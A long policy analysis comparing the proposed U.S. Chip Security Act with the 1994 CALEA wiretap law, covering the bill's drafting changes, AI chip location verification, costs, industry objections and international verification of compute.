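| Reports to BIS | License holder must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Same | Companies must report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require such reports |

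The biggest change is in the second and third rows. The introduced bill required a location check on every exported chip. The committee's version lets Commerce accept periodic audits at the customer's data center instead, so a chip with no tracking feature could comply. Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic." A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips back for the day, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits.

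Some supporters described the bill as if this change had not happened. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill the day before the vote, summarized it as requiring chip manufacturers to adopt "technical security measures." In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar said that the bill would implement location verification. The committee's text allows Commerce to choose location verification but does not require it to.

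The change from "shall" to "may" came after August 2025, since that month's draft still obliged Commerce to require the enhancements it identified. Commerce now "may, not later than two years" after its study, require enhanced mechanisms. The two years were a deadline under "shall," but they now look more like the period after which Commerce's power under this bill expires, although further yearly studies would probably renew it. If Commerce used all the time available, the enhanced mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment, as Rehman points out. The introduced version allowed three at most.

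Although other edits weakened the bill, the committee made its reporting requirement much stricter. The introduced version required a report only when an exporter came across credible evidence of diversion. If the servers in Malaysia stopped responding, the exporter might have had nothing to report. Under the committee's version, an exporter must report when it can't confirm that the chips are still in a permitted place, once it has had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That covers more smuggling, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to transmit its new location. The June amendment then made the reporting requirement optional by changing "includes" to "may include" in the description of the final rule.

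The later versions also target a narrower set of chip movements. The introduced bill covered whether a chip was at the place named on its license, while the committee's version covers whether someone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The June amendment defines such a destination as a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. Moving servers from Malaysia to Singapore without permission would have triggered a report under the introduced bill, but would not under the later versions unless Commerce listed Singapore. Existing license conditions would still apply to the move.

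It is not clear who asked for each edit. Rehman assumes that the chip industry pushed for the longer deadlines. Huizenga said in the committee's statement that the bill had benefited from "industry feedback" and from the Trump administration's technical help. That is consistent with Rehman's explanation, but also with Commerce having asked for more time.

### The choices side by side

The table compares CALEA with the June 2026 amendment, the fullest recent version of the chip bill. It also gives the committee's version where that is known to differ from the amendment.

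| Choice | CALEA | Chip Security Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result or design | Four capabilities; carriers choose the engineering | Reliable verification that a chip has not been diverted; Commerce chooses among methods |
| Who must act | Carriers, with a looser duty on manufacturers | Exporters of the chips; anyone in the supply chain must give Commerce information on request |
| Limits | Law enforcement may not dictate designs or ban services; information services and most encryption are exempt | The bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to hardware; it covers only data center chips |
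| Standard | Industry writes it; anyone can challenge it at the FCC | Commerce writes a rule after consulting the public |
| Payment | Government pays for equipment installed by January 1, 1995 | Companies pay; Commerce is to develop incentives |
| Deadline | Four years, with extensions | One year |
| Relief | FCC extensions and findings that compliance is not reasonably achievable | Commerce can waive requirements that unduly burden American competitiveness |
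| Enforcement | Court orders, then fines of up to $10,000 a day; later, FCC rules | Export-control penalties |
| Security of the feature | One sentence on who may activate a tap | Priority for confidentiality and cybersecurity in the enhanced mechanisms |
| Reports to Congress | Audits every two years | An initial report, then annual reports beginning two years after enactment |

### Results, methods and the power to refuse a license

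CALEA and the chip bill both define a result, but the chip bill would give the government much more control over how companies achieve it. CALEA let carriers pick the method, while the chip bill would have Commerce decide which mechanisms count. The June amendment lets Commerce set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestations from an American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia, while requiring signal timing and on-site audits from a local reseller.

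Varying the method by risk is sensible, since a company that always keeps control of its chips is unlikely to smuggle them. But an attestation, like any self-certification, depends on the company's honesty. The amendment tries to limit this weakness by accepting an attestation only if Commerce finds that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

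The chip bill also includes a penalty that Congress refused to give the FBI in 1994, a ban on noncompliant products. The ban would apply to exports, so a chip without an approved mechanism could not lawfully leave the country. This gives companies a strong reason to comply quickly, but a late or faulty rule would delay their sales, whereas the delays under CALEA hindered the police.

Chips already abroad would be treated much like CALEA's older switches. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so servers already running in Malaysia would not be covered until they were re-exported or transferred. Commerce may verify where previously exported chips are and ask companies for information about them, but neither version of the bill requires it to.

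The bill limits Commerce less than it may seem to. The June amendment states that nothing in it may be construed "to direct" Commerce to require features that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A kill switch would disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The clause does not order such features, but it does not forbid them either. The same list of limits preserves Commerce's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Commerce might still be able to make a kill switch a condition of a license. CALEA's ban on dictating designs was firmer because it denied the authority to dictate them.

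Drafters relaxed two of these limits between August 2025 and June 2026. The earlier draft ruled out any directive to adopt "hardware-based" location verification. The amendment rules out only directives to adopt methods that need physical changes to hardware, so a method that uses a security component already built into the chip would now be allowed. The amendment also protects chips only from mechanisms that might "meaningfully undermine" their cybersecurity, where the earlier draft said "undermine".

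### Who must act and who writes the rule

CALEA put the main duty on the companies that operated the equipment, while the chip bill puts it on whoever exports the product, often the chip's designer or a company that builds servers. The bill exempts companies that only make chips to other firms' designs, as Taiwan's TSMC does for Nvidia. The data center's operator would deal with the auditors or keep the location software running, but an operator outside the United States might never apply to the Commerce Department for a license itself.

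The rule leaves partly open which companies it would cover. The June amendment requires Commerce to ask for public comments on guidance "to clarify the categories of persons subject to this requirement." Resale makes those categories hard to define. If a Malaysian company sells some of its servers to a neighboring company, the American exporter may not hear about it, and the buyer may not know that it has to tell anyone.

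CSET, the Georgetown research center, recommends an arrangement similar to CALEA's single responsible carrier. One entity, which could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party, would always know where a given chip is supposed to be and verify that it is there, even after several changes of owner. The bill allows such an arrangement without requiring it. Commerce may keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and may demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. The drafters had trouble deciding what the record should contain, and the August 2025 draft included the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

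Congress let the telephone industry write CALEA's standard and gave everyone else a right to object. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would write the rule. It would have to consult the industry, academics, cybersecurity experts and the public, among others, but nobody outside the government would have a formal right to have the rule changed. The June amendment also applies section 1762 of the 2018 export-control law. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge federal rules in court.

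This would avoid lawsuits like the one over CALEA's punch list, but it would also remove the check that exposed the FCC's poor reasoning in that case. If Commerce chose an expensive mechanism that caught few smugglers, a company's main recourse would be to persuade Commerce or Congress.

### A year to write and meet the rule

The June amendment divides the year into steps. Commerce would start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment and report to Congress within 210 days on which ones it planned to propose. Proposed regulations would be due by day 270 and the final rule within a year. The deadlines for the report and the proposal would be 60 days apart, and those for the proposal and the final rule 95 days apart. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the report would be due in July 2027, the proposal in September and the final rule in December.

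The telephone industry took more than three years to publish the J-Standard, so one year to write a chip rule looks very optimistic. But the chip bill's task could be much easier. Commerce can satisfy the bill with audits, which need no new engineering, and the bill limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. CALEA, by contrast, required carriers to have capabilities that no manufacturer could yet supply.

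The same flexibility also creates a risk that Commerce, short of time, will meet its deadline by choosing whatever is easiest to put into a rule, perhaps annual audits arranged in advance. The June amendment makes this somewhat more likely. The committee's version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable," while the amendment requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. A cautious report in July 2027 would therefore lower the standard for the December rule.

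The deadlines also set aside no time for companies to comply. Commerce must both issue the final rule and require mechanisms on exported chips within one year. Unless Commerce finished early or delayed the rule's effect, exporters could have to comply on the day they learned the exact requirements. Even CALEA's carriers had ten months after the J-Standard appeared. If the final act kept this timetable, compliance would probably have to rely on audits and attestations for the first months, with signal timing added as companies got it working. Rehman, who worries more about the speed of AI progress than about exporters, points out that one year is a maximum and wants Commerce to act much sooner.

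The FCC granted individual carriers hundreds of extensions under CALEA, but the chip bill has nothing comparable. Commerce could waive requirements only after finding that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. A company could not get a waiver just because its software was late. Commerce would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the 2025 drafts.

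### Who pays

CALEA authorized $500 million to reimburse carriers, while the chip bill offers companies no money, only the prospect of easier exports. The July 2025 draft mentioned faster license processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, and the June amendment directs Commerce to develop incentives and to recommend where export controls could be more flexible for chips that have the mechanisms. Easier exports might be worth more than reimbursement to a company that wants to sell in more countries, but the bill does not commit Commerce to any particular concession.

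The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031. This would pay for about ten employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to finalize regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. These tasks do not include visiting data centers abroad or running location servers, so Commerce would need more people if it wanted its own staff to do either.

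The estimate gives no figure for the mechanisms' cost to exporters. The office reasoned that exporters already need a license and have no presumption of getting one, so new license conditions do not count as mandates under the law that governs such estimates. It counted only the duty to supply information on request, and only for companies that do not need a license themselves, and it expected that cost to stay below the annual threshold of $214 million. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it has left Congress without an official estimate of what the mechanisms would cost. The June amendment would have Commerce analyze that cost after Congress had required the mechanisms.

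When the government had to pay to upgrade old switches under CALEA, it at least had to ask whether each upgrade was worth the money. Nothing in the chip bill makes Commerce bear the cost of a mechanism it requires, although the amendment does tell it to recommend "cost-effective" ones.

### Penalties and the security of the checks

The June amendment treats any violation as a violation of the 2018 export-control law, so Commerce could use the civil and criminal penalties it already applies to smugglers. Commerce would not have to show a court that it had no other reasonable way to find the chips, whereas CALEA required police to make a similar showing before a judge could order a carrier to comply. The Congressional Budget Office expected Commerce to deny more licenses but very few additional people to face penalties.

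The bill goes further than CALEA on security in one respect. Beginning two years after enactment, Commerce would have to study each year whether possible enhancements might introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips, how easily someone could tamper with them, and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. CALEA had no such requirement. But the first study would be due a year after the initial mechanisms became compulsory, and the instruction to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity applies only to the enhanced mechanisms.

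Commerce's record of chips would need protection too. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it could learn which companies held American AI chips and where, much as a carrier's list of wiretaps shows whom the police are watching. The June amendment applies the existing confidentiality rules for export-control information to the bill. Those rules restrict what officials disclose but set no standard for keeping intruders out of a database, and section 105 left the same gap in CALEA.

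### Whether location checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association was referring to location verification when it called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. That description would hardly fit an audit, so the objection applies mainly to one of the methods Commerce could choose under the committee's version.

Signal timing limits how far a chip can be from a server, because the chip's reply cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so that another device cannot easily impersonate it. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers, closer than mainland China. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the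 chip is probably within about 1,000 kilometers.

Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make a distant chip seem close. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is in the right region than at finding a missing one. It cannot establish a street address, but the bill's narrower question about destinations of concern can be answered without one.

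A smuggler could also extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer the server from a computer in Malaysia while the chip runs in China, though this is hard if the chip protects its key well. Or the smuggler could disconnect the chip from the outside world. The server then gets no reply, and the check is useful only if somebody has to report the missing reply and somebody else investigates it. So the change from compulsory to optional reporting could matter more than the choice of technique.

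CSET judged location methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It rated signal timing above other ways of locating a chip, and above inventory software, video inspections and inspections by mail. It also found signal timing cheaper than physical inspections and easier to expand as companies deploy more chips. The bill lists audits and signal timing as alternatives, so Commerce could choose just one. CSET wanted both, with inspectors following up suspicious timing results to find out what is at the location.

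CSET would let each responsible company use the method it prefers during a testing period, after which BIS could require the best one. This is close to what the committee's version permits, and it resembles CALEA's decision to let industry try first, but without CALEA's right to challenge the result. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip company checking its own chips might be reluctant to find that a good customer had lost some.

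Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurance, which Newsroom America reported in November, is weak evidence on its own because he sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing. But on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which rent out computing power on AI chips, to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for U.S. government audits.

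Nvidia would be unlikely to require tracking of its own customers if it thought tracking could not be done. Its announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for the largest seller of these chips, at least when customers cooperate. The announcement is much weaker evidence that tracking would catch smugglers, who have a strong incentive to remove the software or never install it. The requirement also covers only some of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia can change it at any time. A smaller chip designer without similar software might find the one-year deadline much harder to meet.

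At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The bill's sponsors therefore did not have to argue that the problem existed, as the FBI did in 1994 with its list of 183 cases. The main uncertainty is how much of the smuggling a location check would reveal. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but also thinks the debate has given too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

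### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton is sponsoring a Senate companion to the Chip Security Act, but the route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip export measures to the defense bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict equipment for making advanced chips. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

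Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, first signaled support for the three measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and that Scott's was the final approval needed.

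As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Bloomberg reported that negotiators could release the defense bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. Chip measures have been dropped late in the process before. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar export bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense package.

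The final wording also matters, because the committee's version would require companies to report chips whose location they cannot confirm, while the June amendment would have Commerce decide whether to require those reports.

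## How far the comparison with chips holds

Someone who wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act could argue from CALEA in three steps:

1. CALEA made an unwilling industry build a function that the government wanted into its products.
2. AI chips resemble telephone switches in the ways that matter for such a law.
3. So a mandate for chips is workable.

Carriers did build the wiretap function CALEA required, though it took years longer than Congress planned and more than $450 million of public money. A "workable" mandate can mean that companies are able to build the required feature or that the feature does its job once built. For wiretaps, the first usually led to the second, because a carrier with the right software and a trained technician could usually deliver the call. A location check on chips can work for every owner who cooperates and still miss the smuggled chips.

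### The argument about backdoors

Both sides of the published argument about built-in controls have cited the Clipper chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, posted in August 2025, opposed proposals for hardware that could remotely disable a GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI work. Nvidia argued that any such control creates a single point of failure for hackers to attack, in chips that also run medical scanners and air traffic systems, and it cited Clipper as a failed attempt at the same thing. It compared a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but did not object to monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

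The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also cited Clipper when it criticized the Chip Security Act. It warned that the same chips would be sold in the United States and allied countries, so an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government systems or even disable them. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which has a section denying any resemblance to Clipper. None of the three mentions CALEA.

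The critics cite Clipper to show that built-in features invite intruders, but the abuse of intercept software in Greece and the break-ins at American carriers would have been better precedents. The Center writes that Clipper's flaw allowed "unauthorized access" through the government's backdoor, and Nvidia gives a similar account. But the flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 let a user keep the encryption while denying the police a usable key. It did not involve a break-in. Clipper is good evidence that the owner of a device can defeat a feature aimed at the owner, but it does little to show that such a feature invites intruders.

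CAIS Action Fund gives three differences between Clipper and a location check that works by timing signals. The check could arrive as a software update, it could not read what a chip is computing, and companies would run it openly. The second difference is the most persuasive, since a stolen record of chip locations reveals much less than a stolen conversation. The first is less reassuring, because the Greek intruders abused software too. Openness helps outsiders find flaws, but CALEA also had a published standard, and engineers still left out a way to verify who was connecting.

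The group also quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The quotation omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional," which matters because a check that the law requires is not optional. A check that the user fully controls will also not catch a user who is smuggling, so software that meets Nvidia's 2025 description of acceptable monitoring probably cannot resist a dishonest owner.

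Nvidia can no longer easily object that location software is a backdoor. In December 2025 it announced a service that tracks the location of its data center GPUs. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the service had no kill switch. Nvidia is now making the software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies, IANS reports in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It can still object to a remote off switch, or to having Congress dictate its terms of sale.

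### What the two industries have in common

The objections from telephone and chip companies sound alike. Telephone companies complained mostly about price and time, and some manufacturers had the disputed punch-list features ready before the FCC decided whether the law required them. Chip and technology trade associations have asked that location checks first be "validated at a global deployment scale," according to CAIS Action Fund, which replies that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The group is right that no new technology could pass that test before being deployed. A trial with a limited number of exporters would meet the associations' concern without years of delay.

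CALEA's record gives good reason to discount an industry's claim that a feature cannot be built. Critics of location checks also dispute that the checks would be useful, and CALEA's record gives no reason to think that a feature will be useful.

The comparison is looser on how long standards take. The telephone industry needed three years for the J-Standard because "call-identifying information" could mean many different things. A location check only has to establish where a chip is, so engineers should need less time to specify it, though they would still have to agree on how accurate it must be, who runs the servers and how long a chip can go without responding before somebody must report it. A rule that limited how much computing a chip may do would be closer to CALEA, because somebody would have to define which calculations count, and companies would have as much reason to fight over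 that definition as carriers had to fight over dialed digits.

Equipment already in use is a problem in both cases. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist worldwide. Owners could add a software check to many of them, but no update can add a new circuit, so a feature that needs one would exist only in chips made after the rule takes effect. The older switches under CALEA could at least run new software.

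Chips are easier to regulate than telephones in one respect, because a few companies dominate their production. CALEA covered more than a thousand carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator could check that every new chip leaves the factory with a required feature. But the FBI had a similar advantage when it bought software from a handful of switch manufacturers, and many carriers then left that software switched off. Data center operators, many of them abroad, would have to keep the chip feature running.

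### When the owner wants the feature to fail

The most serious weakness in the analogy is that a chip's owner has physical possession of the chip, and an owner who is smuggling wants the location check to fail. Under CALEA, the suspect never touched the equipment that intercepted the calls, and the carrier, though it could be slow or careless, gained nothing from a failed tap.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts the people who might tamper with a chip by their resources:

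- Commercial companies would mostly attack the software, for example by altering the firmware. Signed firmware and secure start-up, which the best chips already have in some form, can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups could measure a chip's power use to extract its secret key, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a license.
- Governments have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it. Doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would cost too much, so Ansari worries more about a government planting a backdoor during design or manufacture.

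Nvidia built the H100's security features to keep cloud customers apart from one another, so they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack," according to a RAND study that Ansari quotes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to attackers with a government's resources among the unsolved engineering problems.

Ansari argues that protection does not have to be perfect, as long as it makes cheating cost more than complying for companies and private groups and leaves evidence when a government tampers. That standard is sensible where an inspector will eventually examine the chip. It suits smuggling less well, because no American inspector is likely to examine a chip in a data center in China. Protection there depends on the cost of cheating, and disconnecting a chip from the internet costs a smuggler almost nothing.

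Even a working check therefore gives investigators only leads, whereas a carrier that could deliver the call gave the police the evidence itself.

### Selling the feature abroad

In 1992 the coalition against the FBI's draft bill warned that foreign customers might refuse American telephone equipment with a trap door. As far as the record shows, most did not refuse it, because many of their own governments also required wiretap access. The equipment gave the buyers' governments a tool for their own police, whereas a location check in chips sold to a Malaysian cloud company reports on that company to the United States and gives Malaysia's government nothing.

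Buyers might get easier access to chips in return. CAIS Action Fund argues that without checks Washington must either block sales to places where smuggling is common or tolerate the smuggling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes a similar argument about countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies of the United States. The exchange is fair only if Washington relaxes its controls, and the Chip Security Act does not commit it to do so.

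China reacted before any mandate for chips existed. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks," including the possibility that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Neither is evidence about the H20 itself, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor.

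Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that talk of backdoors and talk of tracking both harm Nvidia by making foreign customers trust its chips less. The summons supports this, because a bill that had only been introduced brought suspicion on a chip already on sale.

It is harder to judge how much the bill would cost American companies in China, because Beijing has other reasons to avoid their chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that Washington's decision to allow sales of the more powerful H200 did not appear to alter China's effort to build its own AI hardware. Export controls are meant to keep the most advanced chips out of China, so lost Chinese sales would hurt Nvidia more than the bill's purpose.

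Customers in other countries matter more for chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects some of them to turn to Chinese suppliers, but CAIS Action Fund says China cannot yet make enough chips to meet global demand. Nvidia's condition for foreign cloud companies, introduced only days ago, is the first real test of whether buyers will accept location checks.

Telephone companies could pass some of CALEA's cost to American customers, who could not sign up with a foreign carrier to avoid it. Chip companies do have foreign competitors, but the price of a software check probably would not drive buyers away. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne, two researchers who studied location checks in 2024, that a signal-timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. CSET, whose plan adds physical inspections, called the cost "non-trivial."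 Either way, buyers are more likely to object to being tracked than to the price. The Center's warning about extra components and slower chips applies to controls built into the hardware, not to a software check.

### Listening to a call and locating a chip

A location check collects much less than a wiretap. CAIS Action Fund describes it as accurate to about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers, and even that may be optimistic. A server can prove that a chip is that close only if the reply arrives within about half a millisecond, the time light takes to travel 80 kilometers and back. That requires a server in the same area, and Brass and Aarne proposed only "several dozen" for the whole world. In most places the system could probably confirm a country or region but not a city.

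The location check goes further than a wiretap in one respect. Police need a court order for each tap, while the check would run on every exported chip without any suspicion of wrongdoing. Monitoring without suspicion is easier to accept for industrial equipment than for private telephones, and companies already collect detailed data on the chips they run. But the government would get the information without a judge's approval.

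A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it and for what, which is what officials most want to know. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and Tech Policy Press both give the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American cloud company's customers or training a model for a company with ties to China. Its location would be the same, and legal, in both cases. A wiretap, by contrast, gave the police the conversation they were after.

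The gap creates pressure to require more. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington research group, proposed "operating licenses" that would tie a chip's operation to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the Chip Security Act leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, for a later study. Critics have some reason to watch that study closely, because CALEA began with telephone calls and within eleven years the FCC had extended it to cell tower locations, dialed digits and broadband.

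### How ready the other mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026. A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering but no basic research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a mandate or a treaty, along with the setting Ansari thinks suits each mechanism best.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Ansari's rating | Best suited to |
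|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centers, sometimes without notice | Deployable now | A treaty |
| Location check | Servers time a chip's signed replies | Near-term in software | Agreements between two countries |
| Workload attestation | A protected part of the chip signs a statement about the software it ran | Requires R&D | Domestic regulation |
| Compute metering | The chip counts its own calculations | Requires R&D | A treaty |
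| Proof of training | A developer saves copies of a model during training, and inspectors repeat samples of the work | Requires R&D | A treaty |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks whatever goes in and out | Requires R&D | A treaty |
| Off switch | The chip stops unless somebody renews its license | Requires R&D | A treaty |
| Joint approval | A large training run starts only after several governments have signed | Speculative | A treaty |

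Apart from inspection, the mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least developed. One proposed off switch would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, using only about half a percent of an H100's transistors in total. Ansari doubts that circuits so small could also include the defenses they would need against the attacks that smart cards already face.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a September study of controls on running finished models, is more optimistic about attestation. It rates the technique near-term because several cloud providers already sell the necessary hardware, and the remaining work is to connect it to the products people use. The two ratings are compatible because attestation is almost ready for cloud customers checking an honest provider, but not for cases where the chip's owner cheats.

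Ansari concludes that governments should pay for research on the immature mechanisms rather than pass laws that assume they already exist. CALEA's history only partly supports this. Congress required something that no manufacturer could yet sell, which led to a string of missed deadlines but also gave manufacturers a reason to build it. Manufacturers were adapting wiretapping, a decades-old practice, to new switches, which is comparable to adding a location check to chips that can already sign messages. By contrast, nobody has yet built a meter that a hostile owner cannot alter, and a legal deadline would not by itself produce one.

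A chip mandate may also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, then four more years before enough chips have them. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. A mandate depends on a few companies in friendly countries making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken sometime between about 2032 and 2036. If a chip mandate took as long as CALEA's, whose last extension ended almost twelve years after the Act, it would finish in 2038.

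*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the main limit on controls built into hardware is adoption, not feasibility. It argues that manufacturers would prefer one international standard to many national ones. Wiretap functions did spread through international standards groups, but they were already feasible and many governments wanted them. Most of the mechanisms in the table meet neither condition.

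### From a national mandate to a treaty

CALEA operated inside one legal system. Congress could give orders to carriers, the FCC could interpret the orders, and courts could settle disputes. Countries that sign a treaty share no such authority, and each may suspect the others of cheating.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, and American-designed chips in Chinese data centers had to report how much computing they did. The US government would have to believe that Chinese operators had not altered the chips. The Chinese government would have to believe that the chips reported only that number, and that no American agency could use the feature to spy on the data centers or shut them down. CALEA offers little guidance on tampering by operators and none on reassuring the Chinese government. The dispute over the H20 is more informative, because China's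 regulator was suspicious of a chip that, according to Nvidia, had no such feature.

China would have agreed to a treaty feature and could examine it, unlike a secret one. Ansari describes a proposal to publish the design of the guarantee processor so that anyone can check its logic. Publication would help, but it would not prove that the chips a factory ships match the design. The engineers behind that processor also concluded that fully automatic checks on a chip were "unlikely to be feasible," partly because governments would see them as a violation of sovereignty. They suggested requiring most or all of a group of governments to approve a license to train, so that no single country could switch off another's chips, but nobody has built such a system.

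Other proposals would make the trust problem worse. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location before they will function. A country that depended on such chips would be accepting what Nvidia called a kill switch, which a foreign government might control.

The parties would also need to agree on definitions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists questions that an international body would have to settle, such as which chips count as relevant to AI, whether consumer graphics cards are exempt, and what counts as a data center. Americans argued for more than four years over what "call-identifying information" meant, even though an agency and an appeals court could settle the dispute. A treaty body would have no such agency or court unless the parties created them.

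Even a trusted feature gives no information about chips that lack it. Suspects in the United States could escape CALEA by using an app the law did not cover. A country could similarly escape a treaty by running older or domestically made chips in an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification would fail first at such hidden facilities. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to a company, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

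Satellites can spot a data center with about 10,000 H100s because it draws around 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. One image classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with cooling that looks like an ordinary air conditioner. Yet the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor any cluster as powerful as 16 H100s. They acknowledge their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

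If neither side trusts the chips, inspectors can still monitor the machines from outside. Under the plan that Koopmanschap and Barten adopt, operators would gather their chips in buildings monitored by cameras and by meters on the power and network lines, and would switch off any hardware that inspectors could not verify. This avoids relying on a rival's chip designers, but it requires admitting foreign inspectors to some of a country's most sensitive buildings. Nuclear arms control is a closer precedent for that than CALEA, although nuclear material can be detected at a border by its radiation and chips have no comparable signature.

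Researchers have begun to test how much they can learn about a chip's work from an outside meter. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) draws on measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 while it trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as ordinary use of a finished model. A treaty inspector would face the same deception across thousands of chips, from an operator with a government's help.
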